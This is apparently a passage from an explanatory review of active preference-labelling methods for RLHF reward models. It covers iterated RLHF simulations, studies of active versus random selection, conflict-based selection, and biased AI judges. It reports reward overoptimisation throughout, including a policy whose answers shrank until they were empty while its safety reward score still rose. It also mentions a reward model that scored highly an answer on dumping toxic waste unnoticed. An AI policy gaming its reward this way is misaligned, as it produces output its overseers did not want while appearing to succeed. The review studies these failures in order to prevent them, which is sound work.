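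Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that G- and D-optimal design ignore where a confidence interval lies. If the whole interval is above zero, the winner is already clear, however wide the interval is. Their own rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$c\,s - |\hat g|,$$

where $c$ sets the level of confidence. This is how far the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. Three invented pairs, with $c=2$, show how the rules differ:

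| Pair | Estimated gap $\hat g$ | Standard error $s$ | $p(1-p)s^2$ | $2s-\lvert\hat g\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.045 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.120 | 0.7 |

Uncertainty sampling picks A, the widest interval belongs to B, and both D-optimal design and Zhao and Jun's rule pick C.

Their rule can save many labels when pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a true gap of 1 point and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal rule needs about 10,000 labels to identify every winner, and theirs needs about 200. But half of those 200 go to the pair with the 0.1-point gap, where a policy that chooses wrongly loses only 0.1 points.

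The rule also stops checking mistakes that the reward model is confident about. If only the weight on length is uncertain, the rule stops checking the toy reward model's 7-point mistake about a 2,000-word answer once the interval for that weight is narrower than ±0.39 points per hundred words.

Zhao and Jun tested six rules, including their own, on human comparisons from the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on its representations, in batches of 50 labels. Their rule gave the most accurate reward models over 50 runs. Best-of-8 sampling with those reward models also gave better responses, as scored by two larger reward models, though some differences were within the margin of error. Best-of-8 moves the policy by at most 1.2 nats, so this was a mild test of whether the labels prevent overoptimisation.

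A verdict can be unpredictable because the model is ignorant or because people really do disagree. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a rule that separates the two. It draws many reward models $\theta$ that are consistent with the labels so far and picks the pair $z$ with the largest

$$H(v \mid z) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(v \mid z, \theta)\big],$$

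where $H$ is the entropy of the verdict $v$. If every sampled model predicts an even split, the value is zero, because another label would teach the model nothing. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average prediction is still 50%, but the value is 0.53 bits. Zhou and Biyik tested the rule on control tasks, where it worked well, but not on language. It too neglects a region where all the sampled models make the same mistake.

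Other rules favour responses that are likely to be good. Double Thompson sampling randomly draws two plausible reward models and pairs the top-scoring response under each. This concentrates labels on likely winners, so it tends to catch overrated responses, but it leaves few labels on responses that early labels underrated and few comparisons between good and bad responses. A reversed version pairs the top-scoring response under one model with the lowest-scoring response under the other. Its labels compare likely good responses with likely bad ones, but they give little information about which of two good responses is better, and a well-trained policy often has to choose between good responses.

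### Labelling again after each round of training

All these rules choose from a pool of candidates, whereas iterated RLHF, in which developers repeat the labelling and training in rounds, changes the pool. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty.

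One study compared three ways of using the accumulated labels: training each reward model on the latest round alone, on a mixture of rounds the same size as a single round, or on every round together. The researchers restarted the policy from its original version each time. After one round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence. By the fourth round, it stayed positive with all three methods.

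The policies trained with only the latest labels provide some of the best evidence so far that missing labels cause overoptimisation. Their first and fourth reward models learned from the same number of labels from the same gold model. The main difference was that the fourth model's labels compared responses from an optimised policy, and this was enough to prevent the collapse. However, the experiment had no control set of equally unusual responses that the policy doesn't produce, and this part used four random seeds, while the other parts used eight. The experiment also used small models, no human labels and far larger divergences than careful training would allow.

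Pooling all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The fixed-size mixture did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the benefit of pooling came from having more labels. Averaging the scores or the weights of reward models from different rounds did not match pooling. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, however, taking the average or the minimum of their scores came close by the fourth round.

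The gains became small after the third round for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' untested formula also predicts diminishing returns, with improvement growing as the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, their derivation assumes that the policy carries over from one round to the next, while the best results in these simulations came from restarting it.

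Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse if they had already overoptimised. With the mixed labels, their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, while policies that restarted kept improving with the same kind of data. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, meaning the policy's responses had become less varied. Starting from a point between the old and new policies allowed steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting, however, discards useful training along with the harmful part.

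### Two studies of active selection

Two studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether active selection is worth the effort. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that active selection can match or beat older methods with a sixth of the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports little or no benefit over random selection.

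Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt. A selection rule then picked two of the answers, and a language model judged which was better. They used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points:

| How the pair is chosen | Average of four benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
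|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain verdict | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely best answers (double Thompson) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst (reversed) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers treat differences of less than 0.8 points on the benchmarks and 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. By this standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random selection for training the policy and about equal for training the reward model. The improvement came from the two rules that select pairs with a large gap in quality. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules were better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. More than half of the reversed rule's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark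 in which a language model compares answers.

The last row suggests why these gaps help. That method uses no judge and always treats the larger model's answer as better. It still produced the best policy, so much of the gain from DPO may come from learning to write like a strong model and unlike a weak one. The same data produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, and a reward model could indeed fit such data just by detecting which model wrote each answer.

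In "Random Is Hard to Beat", all the candidates came from the policy being trained. Policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters learned by online DPO, in which a judge labels new responses throughout training. The active rule first selected the prompts with the highest entropy, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities of $M$ sampled responses:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \pi\big(y^{(m)} \mid x\big).$$

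It then selected the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The formula adds up the uncertainty over a whole response, so the rule probably also favours prompts that call for long answers.

On general instructions, the active rule did worse than random selection with all three GPT-5 judges, and results with weaker judges were mixed. With the largest GPT-5 judge, policies trained on random pairs beat the starting model 54.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for policies trained on actively selected pairs. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. That overhead is large relative to the cost of an AI judge, but it might be acceptable if each cycle used expensive human labels.

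Oh and colleagues found one possible benefit of active selection, preventing collapses in general performance. On harmlessness prompts with a safety reward model as judge, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with random selection and none with active selection. The standard deviation over the three runs with random selection was 15.9 points, about what one collapsed run and two normal ones would give. On general instructions, active selection sometimes led to similar average losses, so the study is only weak evidence that it prevents collapse.

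The set-ups differ in almost every respect:

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Answers from 30 models | Answers from the current policy |
| Active rules | Five, two of which seek large gaps in quality | One, combining entropy and gaps in implicit reward |
| Labels | All collected before the policy's training | Collected during training |
| Judges | One language model | Three reward models and three GPT-5 models |
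| Measures | Four benchmarks and RewardBench 2 | Win rate according to the labelling judge, and seven benchmarks |

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since neither found that selecting for uncertainty improves a policy more than random selection does. It is still unclear whether selecting for large gaps in quality would also help when every candidate comes from one policy. Oh and colleagues tried this in the second stage of their rule, without success. Several things could explain that result. Two samples from one policy usually differ less in quality than answers from a large model and a tiny one, the policy's implicit reward may be a poor guide to the gap, and the first stage had already restricted the prompts.

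Neither study used human labels or trained a policy by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the selected pairs, so they don't show which rule best prevents overoptimisation.

One of Oh and colleagues' runs shows a limit of on-policy labels. As a Gemma policy was trained against the safety reward model, its average answer shrank from 206 characters to 59 by step 200, and by step 500 all 16 of its sampled answers were empty. Its win rate according to that reward model still rose above 70%. The judge had labelled the policy's own responses throughout training, so the problem was the judge's preference for empty answers, not a lack of labels for the responses the policy produced.

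### Where the reward and the policy disagree

A rule can look for responses that optimisation is likely to promote, instead of pairs whose verdict is uncertain. KL-penalised training changes a policy most when the reward model gives high scores to responses that the policy rarely writes. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, collect labels where the reward model and the base policy disagree in this way. They sample several responses to a prompt and give each one the conflict score

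$$\left|\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations over the sampled responses. They also compare the two rankings of these responses. If the reward model and the policy order $C$ pairs the same way and $D$ pairs in opposite ways, the agreement is

$$\frac{C-D}{\tfrac{1}{2}N(N-1)}$$

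for $N$ responses. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A prompt goes to the judge if the agreement is low and the average conflict score is high. For normally distributed scores, that average is about 1.13 when the rankings are unrelated and 1.60 when they are exact opposites.

In one safety experiment, the policy and the reward model had mostly been trained on different categories of harm. One conflict between them concerned toxic waste, which neither had been trained on. The reward model gave a high score to an answer that explained how to dump the waste without being noticed, while the policy gave it a relatively low probability. Labelling this comparison corrects a mistake in the reward model that reinforcement learning would otherwise amplify.

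A second experiment trained policies to be helpful. A separate reward model supplied the new labels and also scored the final policies. The table compares conflict-based selection with the same number of randomly selected responses, and a higher threshold means fewer labels:

| Conflict threshold | Random selection | Conflict-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
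| 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Without new labels, the policy scored −2.32. Conflict-based selection also did better than random selection at every threshold in the safety experiment, and in both experiments the advantage remained when GPT-4o supplied the labels.

The paper also reports better results at higher thresholds, which it takes as evidence that strong conflicts make the most useful labels. But results also improved with randomly selected responses, which were fewer at higher thresholds and weren't chosen for conflict. Something else must have contributed, perhaps that fine-tuning on fewer new examples disturbed the reward model less. The comparisons at equal numbers of labels are more convincing.

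The rule can only find conflicts among sampled responses. Eight samples per prompt will almost never include an answer that the base policy produces once in 10,000 tries. Long answers also tend to have low total probability, so the score may flag them just for being long. That would be useful if the reward model overrates length, but otherwise it could waste labels.

### When an AI judge supplies the labels

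AI judges make labels cheap enough to collect many more of them, but active selection can make the judges' biases more harmful. Let $\delta(z)$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first response in pair $z$, minus the probability that people prefer it. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, measure the resulting pull on the fitted weights as

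$$b_\xi = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\xi}\big[\delta(z)\,\Delta\phi(z)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is the distribution of the selected pairs. The errors may cancel under one distribution and not under another. Suppose a judge chooses the longer answer 10 percentage points too often on programming questions and 10 points too rarely on essays. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero. If an active rule takes 80% of its pairs from programming, the judge favours longer answers by 6 points on average, and the reward model learns to favour them as well.

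Du and colleagues therefore estimate the judge's bias together with the human reward. Let $A$ be the information about the human reward if the judge were unbiased, $D$ the information about the bias, and $C$ the overlap between them. The information that remains about the human reward is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^{\top}.$$

Suppose there is one reward weight and one bias weight, and judge labels give $A=100$, $D=100$ and $C=90$. Only 19 of the 100 units of information about the reward weight remain, because most of the apparent preference could equally be bias. Trusted human labels add to $A$ without adding to $C$. Adding 20 units of human information raises the total from 19 to 39, so a fairly small number of human labels roughly doubles the information about the reward weight.

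Their method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, selects the pairs that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(G_0\,I_{\text{eff}}^{-1}\big),$$

where the matrix $G_0$ gives more weight to errors that would change the policy more. It could therefore ignore a near-tie that hardly affects the policy, even if the winner is uncertain.

Du and colleagues tested a rule that accounts for an AI judge's bias when choosing which pairs to label, using public comparisons of chatbots, 17 AI judges and 15 labelling budgets. They measured regret as how far the policy implied by the estimated reward departed from the one implied by the human reward. Average regret was 29.1% lower than with a matched rule that ignored the judge's bias. Both rules used the same final estimator, so the improvement came from the choice of pairs. They also show that a poor model of the judge's bias can reverse the advantage.

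### Splitting 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 human comparisons. The reference policy produces some type of response, such as a table, 1% of the time. Training raises that share to 30%, which can happen at a divergence of only 0.8 nats.

The developer plans 3,000 pairs with both responses from the reference policy and 6,000 with both from the current policy. The remaining 1,000 are an audit, which pairs a random response from each policy and stays out of the training data. The table shows how many pairs include at least one response of that type:

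| Source of the pair | Pairs | With the type at 1% | With the type at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reference responses | 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Two current responses | 6,000 | 119 | 3,060 |
| Audit, one from each | 1,000 | 20 | 307 |
| Total | 10,000 | 199 | 3,427 |

If all 10,000 pairs came from the reference policy, about 198 would compare a response of this type with one of another type. If the verdicts are fairly even, the average reward gap between the types would have a standard error of 0.14 points, small enough to notice a large mistake. But only about one pair would compare two responses of this type, so the labels would provide almost no information about which tables are good. Under the split budget, about 540 training pairs compare two responses of this type, and the standard error of the gap between types falls to 0.04 points.

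The share of pairs sampled from the current policy matters even more when a response type is rarer under the reference policy. If the reference policy produces the type once in 10,000 responses, about two of 10,000 reference pairs would contain it. Once the type makes up 30% of the current policy's responses, about 3,060 of the 6,000 current pairs would contain it.

Labels on the current policy's responses help only if the developer collects them after the policy has changed and then retrains the reward model. Three rounds of 2,000 pairs could catch a mistake about one type of response earlier than a single late round. If that type makes up 1%, 10% and then 30% of responses, it will appear in about 40, 380 and 1,020 pairs, counting those where at least one response is of that type. The second round gives the developer useful evidence well before the type becomes common.

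Spending the whole budget on the current policy would leave none for reference pairs. The developer needs these pairs to fit the first reward model, and they also preserve evidence about styles that the policy may later abandon. The proportions here are illustrative, since no experiment has established the best split.

### Rules for a labelling plan

The evidence supports some rules more directly than others:

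| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Pool the labels from all rounds and restart the policy each time | Tested in small simulations with a gold model |
| Compare any active rule with random selection, using equal numbers of labels | Tested, and random selection beat several active rules |
| Keep a random share of every batch | Tested in simulations of adaptive sampling, inferred for language models |
| Record each pair's probability of selection | Tested for ratings of songs and coats, inferred for preference labels |
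| Include pairs that link different kinds of response | Proved for linear rewards, inferred for policy training |
| Judge the optimised policy's responses with new human labels | Tested as a way to detect overoptimisation |

The random share and the recorded probabilities work together. A rule that always takes the highest-ranked pair gives every other pair a selection probability of zero, which reweighting cannot correct. Suppose the rule chooses a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels and a uniform draw from the $N$ candidate pairs supplies the rest. Each draw then selects any given pair with probability

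$$P(z) \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{N},$$

so the weight needed to make the labels represent the whole pool, $(1/N)/P(z)$, is at most $1/\varepsilon$. With a random share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. The developer has to store the probability when the software makes its choice, because reconstructing it later would require the exact model and candidates from that moment.

Without linking pairs, the labels cannot determine offsets such as the one between prose and lists in the earlier example. Part of Zhao and Jun's proof shows, for linear rewards in general, that if no labelled pair differs along some direction in feature space, the labels cannot determine the winner of any pair that differs along it.

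A developer can check for gaps in the comparison data by grouping responses by format, source model and training round, and counting the comparisons between groups. If two groups have none, labelling a hundred pairs with one response from each would usually be a good use of the budget. No experiment has yet measured how much such pairs reduce overoptimisation in a language model.

The final check requires human judgements of responses sampled at random from the optimised policy. Stiennon and colleagues detected overoptimisation in summaries this way. A thousand judgements give a win rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. In the budget example, about 304 of the audit pairs compare the type that became common with another type, so the standard error of its win rate is 2.9 points. If the reward model predicts that people will choose that type 80% of the time and they choose it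 45% of the time, the audit will clearly show the error.

Some of the people who judge these responses should come from outside the group that supplied the training labels, because any bias that group shares would also affect the audit. The judges should also have more time for each pair than the original annotators had. If careful judges reject responses that the original annotators preferred, the developer needs better judgements rather than more labels from the same source.
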